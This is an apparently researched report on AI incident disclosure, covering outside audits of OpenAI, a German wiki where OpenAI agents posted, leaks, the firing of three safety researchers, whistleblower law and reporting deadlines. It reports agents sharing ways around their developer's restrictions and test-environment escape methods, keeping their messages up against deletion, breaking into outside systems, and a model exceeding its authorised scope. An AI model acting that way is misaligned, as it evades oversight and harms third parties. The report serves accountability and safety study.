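Some of the strongest critics were former insiders. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the August investigators and one of three safety staff whom the company later dismissed. He called Altman's September pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that during his last week outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman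 had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer. The dismissed staff have a grievance, but Balesni's account fits the terms that followed.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. It also contrasts the agreement with a METR proposal from October, under which outsiders studying an unreleased model would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar work. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is less expansive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

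OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and can request a formal statement about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

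Both descriptions can be accurate. Apollo will see training data, unreleased models and records of flagged behaviour that outsiders rarely see, and may learn more about its four claims than a team free to look anywhere would. Narrow work has already been useful. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But under the announced terms, the assessors cannot read internal messages or talk to staff without asking permission, as an employee can, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

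Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as independent. thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an organisation that helps fix a training run is in a poor position to judge afterwards whether the run was safe.

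### The terms compared

"Unknown" in the table means that the accounts cited above do not settle the point.

| Inquiry | Chosen by | Payment | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale at OpenAI, 2023–24 | board committee | OpenAI | events behind Altman's dismissal | dozens of interviews; over 30,000 documents | OpenAI released a summary |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | OpenAI | no fee; free computing credits | seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | about 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers; not the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
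| METR on Anthropic's incidents, from September 2026 | Anthropic | unknown | four incidents and related records | transcripts from other periods; staff may share confidential information | unknown |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | unknown | risks, incidents and safety practices | close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | no prior approval; limited redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI | unknown | four agreed claims about covert behaviour | agreed models and periods; approved staff | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not for being unfavourable |

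In every case, the company or its board chose the investigator and could have decided not to appoint one. Payment explains little of the difference between the cases. WilmerHale worked for a client and had broad access, while METR took no fee from OpenAI and had to ask for each dataset.

Lack of time or space does not seem to explain the short August visits either. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend a combined total of roughly 500 working days at OpenAI, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's emergency in August was a fair reason for a short first visit. By November it could host outsiders for much longer, but it did not agree to let them resume investigating the attack.

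Technical necessity does not easily explain the differences between METR's terms at the two companies. Both companies hold similar trade secrets, and METR has experience protecting them. Yet METR's staff can publish without approval at Anthropic, while at OpenAI they work on one training run. Anthropic's exceptions could still be large, because it may redact privileged information and companies often bring in lawyers soon after a serious incident. If Anthropic's lawyers directed its internal investigation, METR might have employee-level access and still be unable to publish much of what Anthropic's staff told it about why the incident happened.

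## How incidents become public before the company reports them

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in, but other people have exposed incidents without asking a developer for anything. What they can expose depends on where the evidence is. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's systems, and an agent that writes on public websites leaves traces anyone can see. The results of an internal test exist only in the developer's records, so the public learns of them from the developer or a leak.

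Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, five days before OpenAI's statement, is the best-documented case of a victim publishing first. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently did not yet know that its agents had hacked an outsider, so it was not withholding the news. In most other cases, someone at the developer seems to have already known about the incident.

### The German wiki

AI agents began writing on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, on 24 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting pages, while the agents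 tried to keep their messages available. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day.

In late August, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity when they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a German wiki. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that nobody had tipped them off. With two colleagues, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

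The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial but good. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Azure, a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact proves much, since anyone can choose a name and Azure has many customers. The visits from OpenAI's network and the sudden stop that followed are much stronger evidence.

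On the same day, Reuters reported details of OpenAI's internal response that the public traces could not show. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier. The officials kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of such activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

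OpenAI's spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". This does not quite answer the allegation, which was about widening an inquiry. Both the allegation and the denial could be true if the lawyers supported investigating one incident but opposed a broader search.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged the "wiki incident" on 5 September. In its statement, reprinted in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had seen the episode as misalignment similar to examples it had already shared, and that it was still notifying parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways. It did not say there when it had learned of the wiki. Reuters asked what the company had known and why it had waited, and received no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’,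 need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

### What OpenAI had already said about such behaviour

OpenAI's defence had some basis, because its research on its internal coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6 had described agents using the internet in unintended ways. Stan objects that the company publishes categories of risk while withholding specific instances. A general warning would not have led the wiki's moderator to OpenAI or revealed to the public that agents had posted under more than 3,700 names.

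OpenAI had also not described the episode when Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company in August with questions about its security incidents. Its reply on 31 August included a footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". OpenAI did not describe these activities or say how many there were, as Casar (2026) complained in a second letter on 2 September. The footnote may refer to the wiki, or to the message board that agents had built inside OpenAI's own systems.

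Casar asked how often internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits, and it seems OpenAI couldn't answer that honestly without mentioning the wiki. Casar also asked how often models had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI could have left the wiki out of that answer, because these agents were allowed to use the web.

If the staff who visited the wiki on 21 June understood what they saw, OpenAI waited 76 days to acknowledge it. Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for "weeks". The June visitors may not have told anyone senior, much as the team that saw the internal message board in May apparently failed to reach the people who needed to know. On 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when OpenAI had learned that agents were using other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.

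A regulator may have known before the public did. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web points out that such reports go to the authorities, not the public. If OpenAI filed its report before 4 September, the company was less secretive than it looked. If it filed afterwards, the researchers may have prompted both the notification and the public statement.

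### What the exposure set off

Within hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar names and phrases. Volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company.

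Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. If those agents were OpenAI's, whoever stopped the activity on DseWiki on 22 June had not stopped it everywhere. A company therefore has good reason to publish even when it thinks an episode is over, because outsiders who know what to look for may find parts that the company missed.

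Some members of the European Parliament responded by calling on the EU's AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves, according to Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

On 16 September, 12 days after the exposure, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six other cases. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*), partly because it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

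The earliest of the six cases was from October 2025, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, so about 11 months passed before it became public. OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months, which can also be right if staff found the October case late. The wiki became public sooner, about 15 weeks after the first edit. But OpenAI had already decided that the wiki was similar to examples it had shared, so it might never have published the case without the researchers. NDTV also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them.

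### Google confirms the Gemini case

A reporter who learns of an incident can ask the company about it and publish the answer. Around 19 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the case, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered outside companies' systems during testing in May. The confirmation came 111 to 141 days after the incident, depending on the day in May, which is longer than the 97 days it took for the Medicare breach to become public.

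Google may already have been preparing an announcement when the Journal published its report, so it is unknown whether Google would otherwise have stayed silent, or how much sooner the public learned because of the report. But Google had had seven weeks since Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins on 30 July to search its own records and publish what it found.

When a company confirms a story, it can limit itself to what the reporter already knows. Google's confirmation left unclear when it had found the break-ins and when it had told the three companies. Google could have spent the summer unaware of the break-ins, investigating them or deciding what to say.

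### Findings leaked from inside OpenAI

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No member of the public was using the model, and nothing suggests that the tests had an outside victim, so the news could hardly have come from anyone but OpenAI or a person with inside knowledge. (If OpenAI approved the conversation with the Journal, this was not a leak in the strict sense.)

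Without the Journal's report, the missing release could have passed for an ordinary delay. Readers probably learned of the decision to hold back the product a few weeks before its absence would have raised questions, and OpenAI might not have given the reason even then. The story reflects fairly well on OpenAI, which found a problem and acted on it, but it is much less useful for judging how bad the problem was. A model that fails to stay within its authorised scope might have opened one file too many or broken into another company, and readers would need the test results to know which.

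The oldest case dates from early 2023, when a hacker took information from an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and trains its models. Management told employees at a meeting that April but decided not to tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer information. The New York Times reported the breach on 4 July 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*.

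The public therefore learned of the incident at least 14 months after the staff did. OpenAI had already decided not to disclose it, so the newspaper probably did not speed up a disclosure that was coming anyway. The delay also shows that leaks are an unreliable substitute for disclosure, because the story took that long to come out even though management had told the staff.

### What early accounts got wrong

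The wiki story changed as other people repeated it. The Reuters story cited "people familiar with the matter", who described officials keeping the episode quiet and colleagues resisting a wider inquiry. In her article of 7 September, Nolan wrote that Reuters had quoted unnamed OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet. The Reuters story does not say this. In three days, a dispute about the scope of an investigation had become a claim that executives had silenced staff, which is a more serious accusation and needs its own evidence.

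The numbers also changed between accounts. The researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites they had found, but some coverage gave 18,000 for the wiki alone, and Blumenthal's letter gives nearly 20,000. Nolan says that agents used the wiki for roughly two months, while SiliconANGLE's dates give about four weeks. These errors are minor. Stan's claim that no automated monitoring caught the activity matters more. It could be true, but a monitor may have been what led OpenAI's staff to the wiki on 21 June.

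OpenAI asked to see the researchers' report before publication, but the researchers and Reuters refused. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not read. But OpenAI disputed an outside expert's view that the agents' tampering with the site was a hacking attempt, which shows it had seen some of the material by 3 September. Sharing the draft might have produced better dates and an explanation of the June visits. It would also have let OpenAI publish its own version first, and the researchers had little reason to trust a company that had known about the wiki for weeks.

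Even careful outsiders have only part of the evidence. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted, but not their instructions or transcripts. They could see that agents were sharing answers, but not whether training had rewarded this or how many other agents had followed the rules. Official accounts can also be wrong, as OpenAI's first statements on Hugging Face were, but a company can check its account against its own records.

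### Harms that are possible but not documented

Publicity can reveal weaknesses that others might exploit. The deleted wiki pages included methods for escaping test environments, and the researchers put the rebuilt pages on a public website. The later searches also drew attention to a university's public traffic log, where agents had exposed one person's access key for a site of FBI crime statistics. Anyone who looked could already find the methods and the key, and the key was for data that the FBI meant to publish. The accounts cited here do not report that anyone misused either.

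A leak could also make later interviews less reliable. Employees who have read a colleague's account in the press may adjust their own, or say less because they expect to be quoted next. This would hardly affect an inquiry into what the agents did, since press coverage does not change the transcripts, but it could matter a lot for the open questions about the wiki, such as when officials learned of it and who opposed a wider search. Several people have already given Reuters one account, and the company has publicly denied part of it, so staff interviewed now will know which answer their employer prefers. None of the cases shows a witness changing their account.

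Another fear is that people will stop writing things down once they expect their messages to reach a newspaper. The closest evidence comes from Schwarcz and colleagues, who found in interviews that lawyers discouraged written reports after data breaches because they were worried about courts, not the press. Staff at AI developers may well behave the same way after a leak, but for now this is a guess.

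### Whether leaks lead to slower inquiries and more leaks

Leaks and delay could reinforce each other. A company that suffers a leak may let fewer people see the evidence, which slows the inquiry. Staff who think the inquiry has stalled may then go to a reporter.

Restricting access to information about an incident can make a leak more likely if it slows the inquiry. Suppose 20 people know about an incident, and each has a 1% chance per month of telling a reporter, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has talked after three months is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If the company cuts the group to 10 people and the inquiry then takes six months, the chance is exactly the same. If the inquiry takes nine months, it falls to about 40%. Halving the group therefore reduces the risk of a leak only if the inquiry takes less than twice as long. The 1% is invented, and the rate might be higher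 among people who are angry about the delay.

The cases support parts of this loop. The wiki story is the best evidence that a blocked inquiry leads to leaks, because the people who spoke to Reuters complained that an inquiry had been blocked. Their motives are unknown, however, and they may have talked because the researchers' findings were about to come out anyway.

There is less evidence that leaks make companies restrict access to an inquiry. OpenAI has since dismissed staff for sharing information, which may make others more careful, but the dismissals do not show that its investigators lost access to anything. Its September framework instead allowed any employee to flag misalignment for investigation and ask for public disclosure. The 2023 breach is also a poor example of leaks and restricted access reinforcing each other, since management told the staff about it and it stayed out of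 public view for more than a year.

Restricting access would have done little to hide the wiki, because Von Arx and Byrd found it without an insider's help. Without the leak, the public would still have learned what the agents did, but the only sign that OpenAI already knew would have been the visits of 21 June.

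## How companies investigate staff who share information, and what protects them

When confidential information appears in the press, the company may open a leak inquiry to find out which employee passed it on. Investigators usually work backwards from the published material. They check access logs to see who opened the relevant documents, search company email and chat to see who discussed them, and interview staff about what happened elsewhere. They have less access to personal phones. California law generally bars employers from asking for an employee's private messages, but lets them ask if they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to an inquiry into misconduct.

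Knowing who used disappearing messages helps investigators list suspects more than it helps them identify the source of a leak. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 people opened a document and one of them leaked it. The leaker used disappearing messages, but so did half of the other 39, for ordinary reasons. Learning that one of the 40 used them would raise the chance that this person is the leaker from 2.5% to only about 4.9%. Because the messages are gone, they can't clear anyone either.

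An inquiry that never finds the source of a leak may still lead to a dismissal, because it is much easier to show that someone used an unapproved app or opened the wrong file than that they gave a secret to a reporter.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's technical contact for the METR and Redwood inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives the fullest account of what happened to them.

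During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

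On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

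OpenAI at first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not say what the information was or how they had mishandled it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

The researchers say they each heard something different. Korbak's post of 8 October (printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026) says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and he points out that talking to METR was his job. He later told the Journal that the complaint was about "unsanctioned channels". These versions are compatible, because METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the Hugging Face logs, and Korbak wrote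 to him on Signal as well as on OpenAI's own system.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni on his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, told the executive immediately.

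In an open letter, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had acted within the company's working norms. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and others in the field. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that they also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups.

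OpenAI said in its reply of 9 October, which Financial Express reprints, that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said the investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. OpenAI agreed with the letter about monitoring and outside evaluators.

### What the two accounts leave open

Both sides accept that OpenAI investigated a leak and that Korbak and Balesni were in contact with Greenblatt, partly on Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, though using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang agrees that she opened the executive's email. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, which makes its objection to her conduct even harder to identify.

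The main dispute is whether any of the three researchers gave confidential information to someone who shouldn't have had it. All three deny it, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. They also disagree with OpenAI about why it dismissed them. Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

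Neither side has published the messages or the investigators' report. OpenAI has not said publicly which information it meant, who received it, or whether the same finding applies to all three people. Its statements do not accuse them of being The Information's source.

Public criticism alone seems unlikely to explain the dismissals. Before he was dismissed, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition to slow AI development. But a company that tolerates criticism may still object to close work with outsiders, and Korbak and Balesni both say the reason they heard was their contact with outsiders.

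The three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which explains why it might not publish its reasons but not why it would withhold them from the researchers. Its lawyers may have worried that a letter would become evidence in a lawsuit. But the researchers cannot offer evidence against an accusation unless they know specifically what it is.

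On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also wanted him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and the researchers do not appear to have sued.

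### When witnesses become suspects

A safety inquiry needs staff to tell investigators things they did not know to ask about. A leak inquiry examines who told what to whom. The same conversation can look like cooperation to safety investigators and misconduct to leak investigators. Korbak's contact with Greenblatt was part of the Hugging Face inquiry before OpenAI's security team treated Greenblatt as a suspected leaker.

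The dismissals cannot have influenced the METR and Redwood report, which came out five weeks earlier, but they could damage any later inquiry. Korbak presumably knew how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and what the investigators had asked for but not received. Before the outside inquiry, he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. A future investigator can still interview Korbak, but OpenAI can discount his criticisms as those of an aggrieved former employee, and he may have to be careful about what he says for legal reasons.

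Korbak also says former colleagues told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company. But the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds, because staff know that three people lost their jobs after talking to outsiders and don't know which conversations the company objected to. Only a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had invited any employee to flag misalignment for investigation.

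The November rules for Apollo's contact with staff are clearer but stricter. They limit whom Apollo may speak to and require a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). An employee who follows these rules is less likely to face Korbak's problem, but may be reluctant to share bad news about a manager on the record.

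Internal reporting does not always help. The House letter, citing The New York Times, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to ship models on time. If this is accurate, the employees did what a company would want staff to do before considering going outside it.

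### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account. Aschenbrenner says he had written a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and sent it to the board after a major security incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later dismissed him over a document he had shared with outside researchers. According to him, the document contained nothing confidential, and OpenAI told him it would not have dismissed him if not for the memo.

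This is only his account, and it conflicts with OpenAI's statement in October 2026 that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. But it shows why a finding that an employee leaked information can be hard to interpret when the employee has recently complained about something else. The employee may really have broken a rule, and the company may also have an unlawful motive.

OpenAI's exit agreements included non-disparagement terms, which forbade departing staff from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his equity so that he could speak freely, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and removed them from its exit papers.

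That June, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to protect whistleblowers better, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Senators then asked Altman whether employee agreements had kept staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

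### The employer's case

A company that tolerates informal sharing and never investigates leaks could weaken a later trade secret claim against a competitor, because US law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model designs are especially vulnerable to leaks because a competitor may need only the idea. Anthropic gives METR far wider access than OpenAI does, but it too tells staff not to share model architectures, which it says have a high risk of leaking. OpenAI therefore had a real reason to protect this kind of information, though it may also have wanted to avoid scrutiny.

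The threat can also come from inside the company. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that court filings also allege he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. Nobody has suggested a link to the three researchers. But a security team cannot know at the start of an inquiry whether it is looking for a worried scientist or a spy, and asking to see phones is a reasonable step if it is looking for a spy.

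Critics tend to give OpenAI's argument about trust too little weight. Balesni could post Greenblatt's proposal where the chief scientist would see it because OpenAI let fairly large groups discuss sensitive research. If those discussions keep reaching reporters, managers will probably limit them to smaller groups, and junior safety staff will lose the chance to object early. But staff also need to trust the company to apply its rules predictably. Unexplained dismissals may protect secrets but make staff less willing to speak in the meetings that remain.

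### What the law protects

An employer can still dismiss an employee who is protected by a whistleblower law. The law gives the employee a legal claim afterwards, but only if it covers that employee, the recipient of the information and the type of problem reported.

California's SB 53 specially protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes most safety researchers and incident responders, but it may exclude an engineer on another team who sees something alarming. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has happened yet, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1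 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

To be protected, a disclosure must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not retaliate for such a disclosure or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

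California's older Labor Code protects employees in any job who tell a government agency or someone senior at work about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. This may help engineers whom SB 53 does not cover, but only if the problem looks unlawful as well as dangerous.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they learned of the breach through work and have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and shows a breach. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority, and may reveal trade secrets if this is necessary to expose the breach. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, and an OpenAI employee in San Francisco probably could not rely on it to challenge a dismissal there.

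US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, serious security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It does not appear to have become law. The House Democrats' request for a promise from Altman suggests that they could not point to an existing federal ban.

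Another federal bill could weaken California's whistleblower protection. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft that Anthropic circulated. It would stop states from requiring AI developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Even if SB 53's whistleblower section survived, employees would have fewer state rules whose violation they could report.

### Telling a regulator, an evaluator or a journalist

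| Who hears it | California | EU | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | protected, if the employee and the concern qualify | protected, if it concerns a breach of EU law that the directive covers | would be protected |
| Evaluator engaged by the company | no specific protection | no specific protection, unless the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | not among the listed recipients |
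| Journalist | no specific protection | protected in limited circumstances | not among the listed recipients |

Staff who share information are safest going to the regulator. If one of OpenAI's incident responders had told California's attorney general in June that agents were getting around controls during a hacking test, SB 53 would probably have protected the responder's job, though a court might have questioned whether the danger was specific and substantial enough. A federal trade secrets law would also have protected the responder from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official, if the sole purpose was to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 covers reports to a "federal authority" but does not define the term, so a member of Congress might not count. The proposed federal Act names Congress.

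Sharing information with an evaluator is lawful and ordinary when the company has authorised it, and does not count as a leak. But the employee depends on that permission, and may learn only afterwards that the company thinks they exceeded it. The 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" proposed that employees be able to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation as well as with the board and regulators. SB 53 adopted versions of the board and regulator routes, but not the route to an independent organisation.

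Korbak's contact with METR would be a weak basis for a lawsuit under SB 53. His internal warnings, and Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive, look more promising because they went to people with authority inside the company. Each would still have to show that the concern met the law's standard and contributed to the dismissal. A general worry that a new design will make models harder to monitor may not qualify. OpenAI could then try to prove that it would have dismissed them for the mishandling alone. If an employee could not first connect the dismissal to a protected act, the company would not need to prove a leak, because most employees in California can be dismissed without a stated reason.

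Employees who go to a journalist have the least protection. The EU directive generally protects them only if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They can go public sooner if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success.

The people who told Reuters about the German wiki would have found these conditions hard to meet. Reuters published the story on 4 September 2026, about a month after the directive began to cover the AI Act. Even someone in Europe who had reported to an authority on the first day would usually have had to wait until November before going to the press, unless an exception applied. They would also have needed reasonable grounds to think that OpenAI had broken the AI Act, and keeping an embarrassing incident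 quiet is not necessarily a breach. If the sources worked in California, SB 53 would not have protected their conversation with Reuters, though it could have protected an earlier complaint to a manager about the same events.

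## What laws and company policies require, and by when

Staff would have less reason to go to a regulator or a journalist if their employer already had to report incidents. The EU and California require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. OpenAI adopted its own targets on 16 September 2026. Only OpenAI's policy leads directly to publication, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

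| Rule in force | Trigger | Start of the clock | Time limit | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | a "serious incident" | not specified | "without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities where relevant | nothing directly |
| EU Code of Practice | serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | the same | nothing directly |
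| California SB 53 | a "critical safety incident" | discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority | anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| OpenAI's policy | misalignment that staff decide to report | probably the decision on how to handle the case | 6 or 12 business days; no figure for larger investigations | the public | a report on the case |

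### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the European market. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act. The article does not set a deadline in days. The deadlines in news reports, including Nolan's, come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply. OpenAI has signed it.

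The Code's deadlines depend on the harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines apply even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

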